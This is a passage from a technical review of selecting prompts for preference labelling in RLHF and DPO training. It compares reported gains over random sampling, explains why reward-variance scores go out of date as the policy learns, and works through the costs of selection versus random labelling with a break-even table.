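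Vu and colleagues' method had a higher average reward than random sampling in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. They ran six rounds of 300 labels, choosing the first 300 at random to train the estimator. Each label covered one of two to five objectives, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. On the safety dataset, Qwen3.5-9B reached 10.72 with the method and 9.37 with random sampling. On the other two datasets, the gains were at most 0.65 on rewards between 68 and 80. The reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

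In the same tests, random sampling beat two older active methods, APO and ActiveDPO, in average reward on the safety data for all three models. Those methods choose whole pairs without regard to the objective, and their labels covered fewer different pairs, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Scores go out of date

A prompt's reward spread changes as the policy learns. Suppose a policy solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. With right-or-wrong rewards, the variances are 0.25 and 0.02, so a developer who wants high spread chooses the first. After some training, the policy solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 30%. The variances are now 0.09 and 0.21, so the same developer would choose the second.

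When a policy is trained on high-spread prompts, the scores of those prompts probably go out of date first, because the policy changes most on them. A reward model's uncertainty changes too. Asghari and colleagues note that once the labels make one response a near-certain winner, comparing that pair again is expected to add little information.

A developer who reuses prompts must therefore sample and score new responses before each selection. Yang and colleagues avoided outdated scores by using new prompts in every round and having the current policy answer them just before selection. A single ranking made before training, like Guo and colleagues' PVar ranking, is safer for one short DPO run than for several rounds.

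None of these papers compared fresh scores with old ones, so we don't know how much reusing old scores harms selection. A developer could find out by rescoring a few hundred prompts after a round and comparing the new ranking with the old. With five responses per prompt, sampling noise alone would make the rankings differ. Scoring the same prompts twice with one policy beforehand would measure that noise, and only disagreement beyond it would suggest that the scores had become outdated.

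### What selection costs

Suppose a developer has 60,000 prompts and wants to label the 6,000 with the highest reward spread. With five samples per prompt, the policy generates 300,000 responses and the reward model scores them. If generating and scoring one response costs $g$ and one label costs $c$, the total is $300{,}000g + 6{,}000c$.

The alternative is to label $k$ random prompts, where $k$ is the number needed to train an equally good policy. Each needs only two responses, so this costs at most $2kg + kc$. The two costs are equal when

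$$c = g\,\frac{300{,}000 - 2k}{k - 6{,}000}$$

The table is based on an assumed cost of 0.02 cents to generate and score one response, which is plausible for a short answer from an 8-billion-parameter model. At that price, all 300,000 responses cost $60.

| Random labels that 6,000 selected labels replace | Selection pays if a label costs more than |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.07 cents |
| 12,000 | 0.9 cents |
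| 7,000 | 5.7 cents |
| 6,000 | never |

If people supply the labels at $1 each, the 6,000 labels cost $6,000 and scoring the pool adds $60, or 1%. Selection then pays for itself if it makes each label 1% more useful than a random one. Scoring the whole pool before each of three rounds would raise the scoring cost to $180, which is still small. When human labels are this expensive, whether selection is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how well the selection rule works.

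Selection costs more than it saves when a cheap model supplies the labels. If a label costs the same as a response, labelling all 60,000 prompts costs $36, including the responses. Selecting 6,000 of them costs $61.20, even though it requires only a tenth of the labels. Selection could still be worthwhile if it produces a better policy or shortens training enough. A developer who already samples and scores several responses per prompt for iterative DPO can rank the prompts at no extra cost, but the reward model usually supplies the labels in that case, so selection doesn't reduce labelling costs.

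The 20-fold slowdown from active selection amounted to 172 extra seconds per cycle on one GPU, or about 14 cents if the GPU rents for $3 an hour. If each cycle collects 64 labels, that adds 0.2 cents per label, which is trivial compared with the price of a human label but possibly several times the price of a label from a small model.

If the policy reasons at length and each response costs 4 cents, scoring the pool costs $12,000. Even if selection halved the number of labels needed, it would save money only if each label cost more than $1.84. That would make it more attractive to predict a prompt's spread from its text, before sampling any responses.
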